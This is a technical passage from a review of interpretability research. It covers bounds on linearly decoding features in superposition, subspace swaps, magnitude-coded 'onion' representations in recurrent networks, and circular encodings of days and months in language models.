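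The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses each feature's own direction as its probe. If all directions have length 1 and no two overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can add at most k × ε/k = ε of interference to any reading. The largest overlap among m random directions in d dimensions is of order √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k gives d of order k² log m / ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove because it must rule out every choice of directions and probes. Garg and colleagues put all the dot products b_i·a_j into an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k.

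One such entry does not break the decoder, so the proof applies the theorem to every block of m/(4k + 1) features, which shows that each block contains at least one interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then gives a minimum number of pairs overall. That minimum is high enough that some probe must interfere with at least 2k other features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and turning on k of those together changes the probe's reading by more than ε.

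Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not change this order of growth. Garg and colleagues prove a similar bound for features that are either on or off, where the probe only has to put the two cases on different sides of a threshold. A nondecreasing function such as the ReLU cannot reverse the order of a probe's readings, so it cannot separate cases that no threshold could. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has the same limit.

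### What the figures 920 and 20,000 mean

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with m = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 100 are on. For nonlinear decoding, k ln(m/k) is about 920, while for linear decoding, (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) is 20,000. A language model with 4,096 dimensions would then be easily wide enough for nonlinear decoding but much too narrow for linear decoding.

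Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the theorems to one. For nonlinear decoding, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in experiments that the transition occurs at a constant of about 2, which would mean roughly 1,840 dimensions, still well below 4,096.

The figure of 20,000 has a more serious problem. Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound under the condition

ε > k^(3/2) √5 / √m,

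and for these values the right-hand side is 2.2. But all strengths lie between −1 and 1, so a decoder that always answers zero is never off by more than 1. The theorem therefore has nothing to say about useful decoders of this size. With 100 features on, it would cover an error of 0.5 only if there were more than 20 million features in total. The version for on/off features states a looser condition, k < √m, but its proof applies Alon's theorem to the same blocks, which takes more than about 4 million features when k is 100. So 920 and 20,000 show how the two requirements scale, and neither is a proved bound.

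A cruder argument does cover this case. Take ε = 0.5 and rescale each probe so that it reads its own feature as exactly 1. The interference from any 100 other features then totals at most 1 on each probe, so the squared off-diagonal entries in that probe's row sum to at most m/k² = 100. The rank of a matrix is at least the square of its trace divided by the sum of its squared entries, which here is at least m²/(101m), or about 9,900. So 4,096 dimensions are too few for a linear decoder that has to work on every input.

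Garg and colleagues' random construction doesn't help at this size either, because it would take more than 2 million dimensions, but a million are enough to give every feature its own. The true requirement is somewhere between 9,900 and a million dimensions.

### Typical inputs need much less

These guarantees cover every combination of k features, including the worst case, in which all the overlaps shift a reading in the same direction and k overlaps of size μ add up to kμ. If the signs of the overlaps are random, they typically add up to only √k × μ. Since μ is about 1/√d for random directions, the width d has to grow with k when the signs are random, instead of with k² as in the worst case.

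Vompa makes this precise. Fix the support in advance, then draw all m directions uniformly from the unit sphere. The chance that interference on a given feature exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over m features gives a total failure probability of at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For k = 20, m = 1,000,000, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.01, this is 160 × ln(200,000,000), or about 3,060 dimensions, which fits in a 4,096-dimensional state. With the same values, Garg and colleagues' construction for all inputs takes about 103,000 dimensions.

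Setting the constants to one in their *lower* bound would give about 1,440 here, less than the 3,060 for typical inputs. That makes no sense as a comparison of difficulty, which shows that such figures mean little without their actual constants.

With 100 features on, Vompa's condition gives 15,300 dimensions as a sufficient width. A narrower state might still work, but 4,096 dimensions would be too few because the interference on each reading would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the interference is normally distributed, about 1,400 of the million features would be misread by more than 0.5, far more than the 100 that are on. Nonlinear decoding should still work with 4,096 dimensions if the constant of 2 holds at this scale.

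The result for k = 20 is consistent with the earlier bound, by which a linear readout of 8,192 equally varying features in 4,096 dimensions loses at least half of the variance, because the bound concerns the total error over all features rather than the error in each reading. With 20 features on at strength 1, each of the million readings in a 4,096-dimensional state is off by about 0.07, which hardly matters for any one feature. But the squared errors add up to about 4,900, compared with 20 for the true strengths, so the readings are a very poor reconstruction of z. A threshold at 0.5 removes nearly all of the error, but thresholding is nonlinear.

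Vompa's probability is over the random draw of the directions, whereas a trained network has one fixed set of them. Still, if each support fails for 1% of draws, then at most 10% of draws can fail on more than 10% of supports, so most sets of directions work for most supports. The bigger assumption is that the directions are independent of which features occur together, which training probably violates for correlated features. Vompa calls the link to real language models speculative.

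Probes trained on data may also rely on features that usually accompany the target. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by leaving certain combinations of synthetic features out of the training data. The task was to tell whether one feature's strength was above 0.5. On the unseen combinations, a linear probe was right about 83% of the time with up to 500 features. They also gave the true feature directions to FISTA, an iterative algorithm that trades off reconstruction error against the l1 total. A classifier trained on its output scored about 97%, even with 10,000 features. The true directions in a language model aren't known in advance, so this result is an upper limit on what sparse inference can do, and learning the directions is a separate problem.

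### Reading with a ReLU

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout from the toy models of superposition, ReLU(Aᵀh + b), which takes the dot product of the state with every direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Each feature is either on or off, and the readout succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the features that are on.

Unlike Vompa, they fix the directions and randomize the input, turning each feature on independently with probability k/m. If the directions have unit length, spread evenly over the space and overlap little, the readout succeeds with high probability for k up to order d/log m. Vompa finds the same growth. One can check whether a given set of directions meets these conditions.

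For a million features in 4,096 dimensions and a failure rate of 1%, the explicit guarantee allows an average of only about 16 active features, even if the largest overlap is about 0.016, the smallest that geometry permits. The guarantee does not apply if the largest overlap exceeds 0.039. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.11, so this theorem does not cover them, although Vompa's does.

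The worst case has an exact test, which compares the readings of a feature i in the two situations that are hardest to tell apart. In the first, i is off and the k features with the largest positive overlaps with it are on. In the second, i is on together with the k − 1 features whose overlaps with it are most negative. If the first reading is lower than the second for every feature, suitable biases make the readout work on every input with at most k active features. Otherwise, no biases do. The test only requires sorting the overlaps, whereas the null space property is hard to verify for a given set of directions.

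For Gaussian directions, the test allows k of order √d at most, consistent with Garg and colleagues' finding that the required dimension grows quadratically with k. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the proved bounds leave a wide range for the largest allowed k, from 2 to 215.

If the feature directions form an *equiangular tight frame*, in which all overlaps have the same size and are as small as possible, we can calculate exactly how many active features the readout is guaranteed to handle. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, it works on every input with up to three active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also plot an input with six active features on which it still works.

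### Feature directions and probes

Garg and colleagues show that features can be linearly readable without having nearly perpendicular directions. The interference of feature j with feature i is b_i·a_j, the dot product of i's probe and j's direction, so a feature's direction only has to be nearly perpendicular to the probes of other features.

They construct an extreme example. Start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c_1, …, c_m, a* and b*, and set

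a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*.

The shared parts a* and b* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every c_i, so b_i·a_j is still close to 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise. With λ = 3, every feature can be read accurately, even though any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 and a feature's own direction and probe have a similarity of only about 0.1. This requires a larger width, because the bound on d grows by a factor of (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 here.

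This arrangement relies on long vectors. If directions and probes both have length at most 1 and the permitted error approaches zero, each probe must line up with its own feature's direction, and different features' directions must become perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder has separate weights for reading a feature and for writing it back, and people have disagreed about which is the feature's "true" direction. In Garg and colleagues' account, a feature has both a direction and a probe, and they can differ.

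### From reading to swapping

These bounds all concern reading, but a swap also has to write. If probes and directions coincide, an orthogonal swap writes along a_1 the difference between two readings of feature 1, one from the source and one from the base. If each reading is within ε of the true value, the amount written is within 2ε of the true difference.

The typical case is easier still for one chosen feature, because the other readings don't have to be accurate. Suppose 40 other features differ between base and source, each by at most 1. If the feature directions are random, Vompa's bound for a single feature gives an error below 0.5 with 99% probability at about 1,700 dimensions, regardless of how many features the network stores.

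Reading a feature accurately is not enough to localize it if its probe and its direction differ. Garg and colleagues illustrate perfect linear decoding with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. If the directions are 60 degrees apart in a plane, two probes can read both features' strengths exactly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

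If the base has only "happy" on and the source only "cat", both at strength 1, then swapping in "cat" should leave both features at 1. An orthogonal swap along the "cat" direction leaves "happy" at 1 but raises "cat" only to 0.5, because it counts half of the base's "happy" as "cat". An orthogonal swap along the "cat" probe brings "cat" to 1 but lowers "happy" to 0.5, because moving along the probe also changes "happy". Swapping the whole plane copies the source, which turns "happy" off. Orthogonal swaps along other lines fail too, but an oblique swap that reads with the "cat" probe and writes along the "cat" direction leaves both features at 1.

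## Variables stored by magnitude in recurrent networks

An oblique swap can separate "cat" from "happy" because each feature has its own direction. A network can also store several variables along the *same* direction at different magnitudes, the way a decimal number stores its digits. To change the 7 in 0.372 to a 5, we subtract 0.02. But the size of the change depends on the digit already there, so we have to read that digit first, which requires rounding. We subtract 0.3, multiply the remaining 0.072 by 100 and round down to get 7.

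A linear function can't isolate the middle digit of 0.372, because multiplying the number by a constant rescales all three digits together. A subspace swap can't replace that digit on its own either. If the source is 0.951, swapping in its middle digit should give 0.352. But a one-dimensional space has only two subspaces, the point zero and the whole line. Swapping the point zero leaves 0.372 unchanged, and swapping the whole line gives 0.951.

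### Why no subspace isolates one position

More dimensions don't solve the problem. Suppose a network stores a sequence of tokens (symbols) as

h = s_1 e(t_1) + s_2 e(t_2) + … + s_L e(t_L),

where t_j is the token in position j, e(t) is the vector for token t, and s_j is a number that depends only on the position. Every position uses the same token vectors, so only the scale shows which position a token is in.

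A swap of position 1 should copy the source's first token into the base and leave the other positions alone. For two tokens A and B, let v = e(B) − e(A). If the base and source differ only in position 1, with A in the base and B in the source, their states differ by s_1 v. The swap must add this whole difference to the base, so Pv = v. If the same two tokens differ only in position 2 instead, the states differ by s_2 v and the swap must leave the base unchanged, so Pv = 0. Both conditions can hold only if v is zero, in which case A and B have the same vector and the network can't distinguish them.

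This proof doesn't assume that P is orthogonal, so oblique projections fail too. A similar argument rules out edits that apply different matrices to the base and the source. These edits could work only if the data were restricted so that the same replacement never occurred in both positions, for example if the first position always held a letter and the second a digit.

### Networks that repeat a list

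Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code much like this in trained networks. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and update a single state. The networks read a list of one to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeated it, so the state had to hold the whole list by the end of reading. While repeating, each network received its own previous output as its next input (*autoregressive* decoding). After training on a million lists, networks with 48 neurons repeated 95% of new lists exactly, networks with 64 neurons repeated 97%, and larger ones made almost no mistakes.

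Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of DAS that learns one rotation for all nine positions, which makes the nine subspaces perpendicular. The subspaces might need different sizes, since every list has a first token but only about one in nine has a ninth. This version of DAS therefore also learns an *assignment matrix*, which assigns each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. Unassigned coordinates could hold other information, such as list length. Each swap used an all-or-nothing assignment, while gradient descent adjusted a soft version.

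Suppose the target output is "b d a c". In a test of positions 1 and 3, the base is the target with random tokens in those positions, and the source is the target with random tokens in positions 2 and 4. Swapping the source's subspaces for positions 1 and 3 into the base should then make the network output the target. Each position had a 50% chance of being swapped, and a trial counted as a success only if the whole output was right.

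The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. An autoregressive network could look up the pair that starts with its last output and then output that pair's second token. Pairs alone aren't enough for a list like "A B A C", where A is followed first by B and then by C, so the network would need another mechanism. Each token except the first and last belongs to two pairs, so this test changed one token per trial and swapped both of its pairs.

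The third guess was that position is stored as magnitude, and they tested it with an edit that rescales learned token vectors. These are the average accuracies over five networks of each size:

| Method | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap of token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
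| Magnitude edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two largest networks have a subspace for each position. At 256 neurons, only the subspaces for pairs of tokens work well, and at 64 or fewer, neither kind works at all. The failure at 64 or fewer isn't just due to the single-token test changing several positions at once, because the pair test changes only one position, and a network with a separate subspace for each token would have passed it too.

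### How the magnitude code works

The idea for the third hypothesis came from the networks' gates. Each neuron in a GRU has an *update gate* z, between 0 and 1, which controls how much of its value gets overwritten at each step:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate.

The network computes the candidate from the new token and the old state. In a network with 1,024 neurons, the gates of different neurons closed sharply at different positions. A neuron keeps its current value once its gate closes, so each position ends up with its own set of neurons.

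In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together. For example, if a neuron's gate takes the values 0.6, 0.24 and 0.096 over three tokens, the three candidate values have weights of 0.41, 0.22 and 0.10 in the final value. The same neurons store all three tokens, with the earliest at the largest scale.

Csordás and colleagues call these *onion representations* because the network reads them by peeling off one layer at a time. They illustrate this with a toy model that adds the first token's vector to the state at scale 1, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16, and so on. When the output phase begins, the first token dominates because the scales of all the later ones add up to less than 0.67, and the output layer identifies it. The model then receives this token as its next input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the second token as the largest. Any ratio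 below 0.5 between successive scales keeps the current token larger than all the later ones combined. They trained only the token vectors and the output layer, and all five runs reached perfect accuracy.

For the trained GRUs, the edit that replaces an old token in position j with a new one is

h' = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b.

E contains a learned vector for each of the 30 symbols. The parameters g, γ, β and b each have one learned value per neuron, and ⊙ means multiplying neuron by neuron. The term γ^j lets the scale shrink exponentially with position. The decimal example follows the same formula, with each digit's "vector" equal to the digit itself and s_2 = 0.01, so changing the 7 to a 5 adds 0.01 × (5 − 7) = −0.02.

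As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, and accuracy fell to 21%. The scale could still change with position, but only linearly, so the drop suggests that the exponential decay matters.

The edit gets the old token from the input list, whereas a real swap would have to read it from the state. Csordás and colleagues built a probe that does this by finding the most prominent token, subtracting its scaled vector and repeating, much like greedy methods for sparse inference. On networks with 64 neurons, it recovered the full list 97% of the time. With this probe, one can read the tokens from both states, exchange the token in one position and rebuild the base state. This swaps coordinates that are a nonlinear function of the state.

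Probes that decoded the whole list at once did much worse on the same networks. A linear probe got 1% of lists right, and a small feedforward network got 4%. A new GRU decoder got 98% when it received its own outputs as inputs, but only 25% when it didn't. A deep enough feedforward network could in principle do all nine subtractions in successive layers, so Csordás and colleagues go too far in concluding that decoding is impossible without this feedback.

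The number of layers that fit is also limited. *Repeat After Me* (2024), a theoretical comparison of model types, proves that models with a fixed-size state can't copy sequences unless the state's memory grows linearly with their length. Nine tokens from 30 symbols take only about 44 bits, which is very little for 64 neurons, but the smallest layers need precise numbers. In the toy model, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, while numbers between 0.5 and 1 in the 16-bit format bf16 are about 0.004 apart. Rounding would therefore erase the ninth token from a neuron with a value in that range. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that GRUs easily learn this code in bf16, perhaps because many neurons store redundant copies.

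### Is it just a lack of room?

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use magnitude because they have too few dimensions to give each combination of token and position its own perpendicular direction. With 30 tokens and nine positions there are 270 combinations, but a 64-dimensional state has only 64 perpendicular directions. A magnitude code needs only 30, one for each token.

But the experiments show that a small hidden state alone doesn't force a network to use the magnitude code. They also trained GRUs that received a blank token at every output step instead of their previous output, so these networks couldn't use their own outputs to remove layers of the code. With 64 neurons, they solved the task perfectly, and swapping token-pair subspaces worked 95% of the time. With 128 neurons, swapping single-token subspaces worked 100% of the time. So 64 dimensions are enough for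 a linear code, which did slightly better on the task than the magnitude code. These results also show that DAS can find subspaces in a state this small when they exist.

This is less surprising if the token-position features don't have to be perpendicular. At most k = 9 of the m = 270 features are active at once, and the rule of thumb from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' sparse recovery experiments, 2k ln(m/k), gives about 61 dimensions. The 30 tokens in one position can also share a few dimensions, as long as the output layer can separate them. The 128-neuron networks have about 14 dimensions per position on average.

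Limited space probably does matter in networks with 48 neurons. Those without feedback had trouble learning the task, and none of the three interventions worked well on them, whereas those with feedback still repeated 95% of lists.

A network may not use a magnitude code even if the magnitude edit works on it. The edit was 95% accurate on the 512-neuron networks and 94% accurate on the 1,024-neuron ones, which have a linear subspace for each position. It also worked at least 92% of the time on networks without feedback that had 256 neurons or more. Csordás and colleagues think this is because every neuron has its own decay rate, so a mixture of fast and slow rates can imitate gates that close sharply at different times. A change to position 1 then falls mostly on some neurons and a change to position 2 mostly on others, which is nearly the same as giving each position its own subspace. The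 better evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks is that the edit works while subspace swaps fail. The gradual gates and the probes that need to peel also support it.

The separate decay rates also mean that the impossibility proof doesn't strictly apply to these GRUs. The proof assumes that all neurons share one scale per position. If each neuron has its own scale, the same token points in a somewhat different direction in each position, and the two requirements on P no longer apply to the same vector. Exact linear edits may still be impossible because the state has too few dimensions. If the 30 token vectors are linearly independent and stay so after scaling, there are 29 independent ways to change the token in each position. A 64-dimensional state could keep these changes separate for two positions but not for nine. The subspace swaps in the small networks may therefore fail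 partly because positions share directions and partly because the state is too small.

### How this differs from superposition

In superposition, "A in position 1" and "A in position 2" would be two features with different but overlapping directions. In a pure magnitude code, they have the same direction and differ only in length, which changes what sparse recovery can do.

One can still write the state as h = Az, with one column of A for each of the 270 token-position features. In Garg and colleagues' terms, this is a linear representation without linear accessibility. Csordás and colleagues call it a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode all concepts as directions. The two groups disagree mostly about what "linear" means. The features add up linearly, but a direction alone no longer identifies a feature.

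If feature strengths could take any value, no method could recover them. With the toy model's scales, A in position 1 at strength 0.4 gives the same state as A in position 2 at strength 1. Minimising the l1 norm would select the first because 0.4 is less than 1, even if the second is true. The code works only because each strength is exactly 0 or 1 and each position has one token.

Alternatively, we could treat the 30 tokens as the features. Thirty directions fit into 64 dimensions without superposition, and a linear probe could read the total strength of each token. If token C is in positions 2 and 3, its total strength is 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56. The nonlinear step is to work out from 0.56 which positions C is in.

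*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) covers both kinds of code in one framework. It describes a state as a sum of *fillers*, such as tokens, each multiplied by a vector for its *role*, such as its position. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can recover the filler in any role. A magnitude code replaces each role vector with a single number, and two numbers are never linearly independent, so linear recovery fails.

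They fitted sums of fillers and roles to the states of recurrent networks with 256 neurons that copied or reversed lists of six tokens. When they replaced a network's state with the fitted one, the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average. Yet in some of the GRUs and LSTMs (two kinds of gated recurrent network), linear probes couldn't read every position accurately. A sum of fillers and roles can therefore describe a state almost perfectly even when linear probes can't accurately read every position from it.

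Recurrent networks can also store earlier inputs in ordinary superposition. Shi and colleagues review work on small networks that must output an input from several steps ago. The linear version multiplies its state by the same matrix at each step, so the direction of a stored input can change over time. If the matrix rotates the state, older and newer inputs point in different directions. If it only shrinks the state, they all share a direction, and only their size indicates how old they are.

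### When a number is easy to swap

If a count is stored as the distance along its own direction, a swap can replace that distance. Storing variables as magnitudes becomes a problem when several of them share a direction.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) used DAS to look for counts. The networks received between one and 20 "demonstration" tokens, followed by a trigger token. They then had to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, and stop. A natural algorithm counts up during the demonstration and back down during the response. It needs two variables, the current count and the phase of the task.

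In a version of the task where the response token differed from the demonstration tokens, an orthogonal swap of the count worked 95% of the time in 128-neuron GRUs. Along the main directions of variation in one such network, the state moves in a line as the count goes up, jumps sideways at the trigger, and then moves back along a parallel line. The swap works because count and phase are close to perpendicular, so it can change one without changing the other.

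Another version used the same token for both demonstration and response, and orthogonal swaps of the count worked only 37% of the time. Grant and colleagues then let DAS learn any invertible linear map (plus a constant shift) instead of only rotations, and accuracy rose to 99% in both versions. This is expected if the count and phase directions overlap but remain linearly independent, because an invertible linear map allows oblique projections. The change would not help with a pure magnitude code, for which no linear map works.

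However, the extra flexibility makes the result harder to interpret. A different algorithm keeps two counts, one for demonstrations and one for responses, and stops when they are equal. With general linear maps, its variables also scored between 92% and 98% in the GRUs. The current count is the difference between these two counts, so the algorithms' variables are linearly related. Grant and colleagues conclude only that one can recover and change count and phase linearly in the network with 37% orthogonal accuracy, not that the network has distinct variables for them.

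A third hypothesized algorithm, based on how the states seemed to move in the harder version, fitted less well. Even with general linear maps, it reached 89% in that version and 72% in the other. The type of network also mattered. In LSTMs, orthogonal swaps of the count worked 96% of the time on the harder version.

Orthogonal swaps tended to work better in wider networks, as they did in Csordás and colleagues' GRUs. Grant and colleagues speculate that two variables are more likely to be perpendicular when there are more dimensions. Swaps also failed more often for large counts and when the source and base counts were far apart, so the counts behave somewhat like positions on a continuous scale, although the task uses only whole numbers.

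### Do transformers store variables this way?

Csordás and colleagues suspected that magnitude codes could arise in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, but didn't test it. Language models have to fit a very large number of features into a limited state, which might favor such codes. But a transformer has less need to pack a list into one state, because its attention layers can read the states of earlier tokens. Magnitude codes are also much better suited to reading items in a fixed order than to looking up any item at any time.

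Grant and colleagues found that some transformers avoid such a running store. In two-layer transformers, they replaced the latest state after the first layer with a state from another sequence. In about 96% of trials, the output continued as it would have without the replacement. These transformers recomputed the count from the earlier tokens at each step. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs a new attention layer for each update to a running state, so a shallow one can make only a few updates. The proof doesn't rule out magnitude codes for other variables in deeper models.

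Several studies from 2026 examine whether transformers store information in the direction of a state or in its *norm* (its length). In the usual design, each block normalises its input before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that this makes the block's computation depend far more on the state's direction than on its norm. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that rotating one large component of the state was much more disruptive than shrinking it.

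In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the states of seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on states rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes on the original states, while probes given only the norm (the state's length) stayed near chance. The norm still affected how well the models wrote. When they pushed states strongly towards a concept, making the states 20% longer reduced perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of about 1.8, with little effect on the concept itself.

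These results do not rule out magnitude codes in transformers, because normalisation removes the overall norm but preserves relative scales. It divides the whole state by one number, so three tokens at scales 1, 0.4 and 0.16 keep the same ratios. Replacing the second token changes the direction of the state, even though the token's position is stored as a magnitude. A state could therefore pass every test of directional coding and still store tokens at layered scales. Csordás and colleagues' peeling probe normalises its input partway through its classifier and still reads the small GRUs almost perfectly.

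Conversely, norm can carry information without any layers. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the state at the first position, which always holds the same start token, has a norm about 14 times the typical norm at later positions. This clearly marks one position, but it doesn't put several variables on the same direction.

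The evidence on norm is also more mixed than the probe results suggest. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026) moved states in the language model Pythia-410M by equal distances, either by rotating them or by changing their length (norm). For the smallest moves, rotation increased prediction loss 42.9 times as much as changing the length did. But on a test of subject-verb agreement, a medium-sized change in length reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while a rotation of the same size reduced it only to 87.9%.

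One suggested explanation is that norm encodes how deep a word is in the sentence's grammatical structure. This explanation is weak, because the reported correlation is only 0.142, which means norm and depth share about 2% of their variance. Changing a state's norm also changes how much the state contributes relative to what later blocks add to it, which could do damage even if norm encodes nothing. In another model, TinyLlama, the result for prediction loss was reversed, and small changes in norm did about five times as much damage as rotations.

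*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists the GRU result as its only example of an onion-like code. Most of the nonlinear codes it lists for transformers are circles and spirals, which represent things like days of the week and numbers. The lack of a transformer example is weak evidence that transformers don't have onion-like codes, because most methods researchers use would find only linear codes. A direct test would look for one direction that stands for different variables depending on its strength relative to the rest of the state.

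## Variables stored on curves

The circles and spirals in transformers are much easier to swap than onion representations, because a variable on a circle has two dimensions that it doesn't share with other variables. A subspace swap can transfer that variable if the subspace contains the whole circle and other features have no component in it.

### A day on a circle

Suppose a network stores the day of the week as

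h = cos(θ) u + sin(θ) v + (everything else),

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and θ goes up by a seventh of a turn each day. With Monday at angle 0, the coordinates are:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along u | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Along v | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

These coordinates are a nonlinear function of the day, but all seven points lie in the plane spanned by u and v. Swapping the base's component in that plane for the source's replaces both coordinates, so the base then encodes exactly the source's day.

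Swapping only u mixes the two days. If the base has Tuesday and the source has Friday, the result is (−0.90, 0.78). That point is outside the circle and is closest to Thursday, which was in neither input. If the base has Thursday and the source has Friday, the swap changes nothing, because the two days have the same coordinate along u. No other single direction works for every pair either, because the differences between days point in many directions across the plane and a one-dimensional projection can preserve only one of those directions.

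Moving in a straight line between two days also leaves the circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday is the point (0.05, 0.22), which is less than a quarter as far from the centre as any real day. On a circle of months, January and July are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. A full swap of the plane avoids such points because it moves fully to the source's day. Partial edits produce them, as happens early in training with the soft boundaries of Boundless DAS.

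*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports circles of days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It defines a feature as *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and breeds of dog into parts that never occur together. A circle of days splits in neither way, because the coordinate along u strongly constrains the coordinate along v, and most days have nonzero coordinates along both. The radius of the circles also varied with the strength of the feature, so the overall shape is more like a cone. Transferring the strength as well as the day would take a third dimension.

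To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts right. The researchers fitted a linear probe that maps the state's top five principal components (the directions in which it varies most) onto a circle, then moved the state to another day's point. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state did. For points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

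However, these edits also set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. The experiment therefore shows that the circle is enough to supply the day, but not that one can change the day and keep the other variables. For the same reason, the results aren't fairly comparable with those from swapping all five principal components, which usually did worse but left the rest of the state unchanged.

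### When two dimensions are not enough

Two dimensions are enough for the seven days of the week, but a variable with more values may need more. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. The average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't guarantee that swapping the probe's direction will transfer the variable.

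Gurnee and colleagues think the curve is a compromise between placing the counts along a single line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. Along a line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require states of very different lengths. Separate perpendicular directions would use 150 dimensions.

Intervening on the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Claude predicted a line break. The test prompt had 42 characters on its last line. In three early layers, the intervention subtracted the part of the average state for 42 characters that lay inside the subspace, and added the corresponding part of the average state for another count.

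Because this edit adds the difference between two averages, an unrelated feature inside the subspace mostly keeps its base value, whereas a swap would replace it with the source's value. But the edit requires knowing the counts in advance, and its success doesn't show that the subspace holds only the count. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such a subspace may also hold many other features in superposition, though they consider this less likely here because the count is active almost all the time. Deleting the subspace had a large effect on prediction only where the next token was a line break, which also suggests that the subspace holds little of importance besides the count.

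### How Llama adds months

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does not find the month six months after August by rotating halfway round a circle of months, which would be an obvious method for a model that has such a circle. They tested the model on months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, with ordinary addition for comparison. When the number to add was no more than one full cycle, the model got 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions right.

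Feucht and colleagues ran DAS separately for each task, on the state at the last token of the prompt. The month swap described earlier also worked for weekdays, hours and the number to add, with over 95% accuracy, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. After the block, DAS isolated the answer with 100% accuracy. As with months, eight dimensions worked best for weekdays, while 16, again the largest size tried, worked best for hours and addition.

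Linear probes found a circle of months at the month's own token in every layer, but at the last token they didn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, where no circle for the answer was found, Llama adds ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and only later turns 14 into February.

Patching between tasks supports this. When Feucht and colleagues patched the state for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, using the combined answer subspaces of both tasks, Llama tended to output 14. Such patches produced the expected sum over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, though both sums correspond to September. When Llama had answered the month question wrongly, the patch still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

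The subspace DAS identified as the "output month" seems to hold the sum. IIA would be the same either way, because swapping in 14 leads to February just as swapping in February would.

The sum lies on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The circle with period 10, for example, gives the last digit. Each circle takes two dimensions, except the one with period 2, which only separates odd from even and needs one. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 would therefore take seven dimensions. This is consistent with the eight that worked best for months, but it may be a coincidence given how the sizes were capped.

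Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition at layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others only cut it to 86%. They also steered the answers to all the tasks with circles fitted only on addition, but had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. These circles alone may therefore not be enough to override the rest of the computation.

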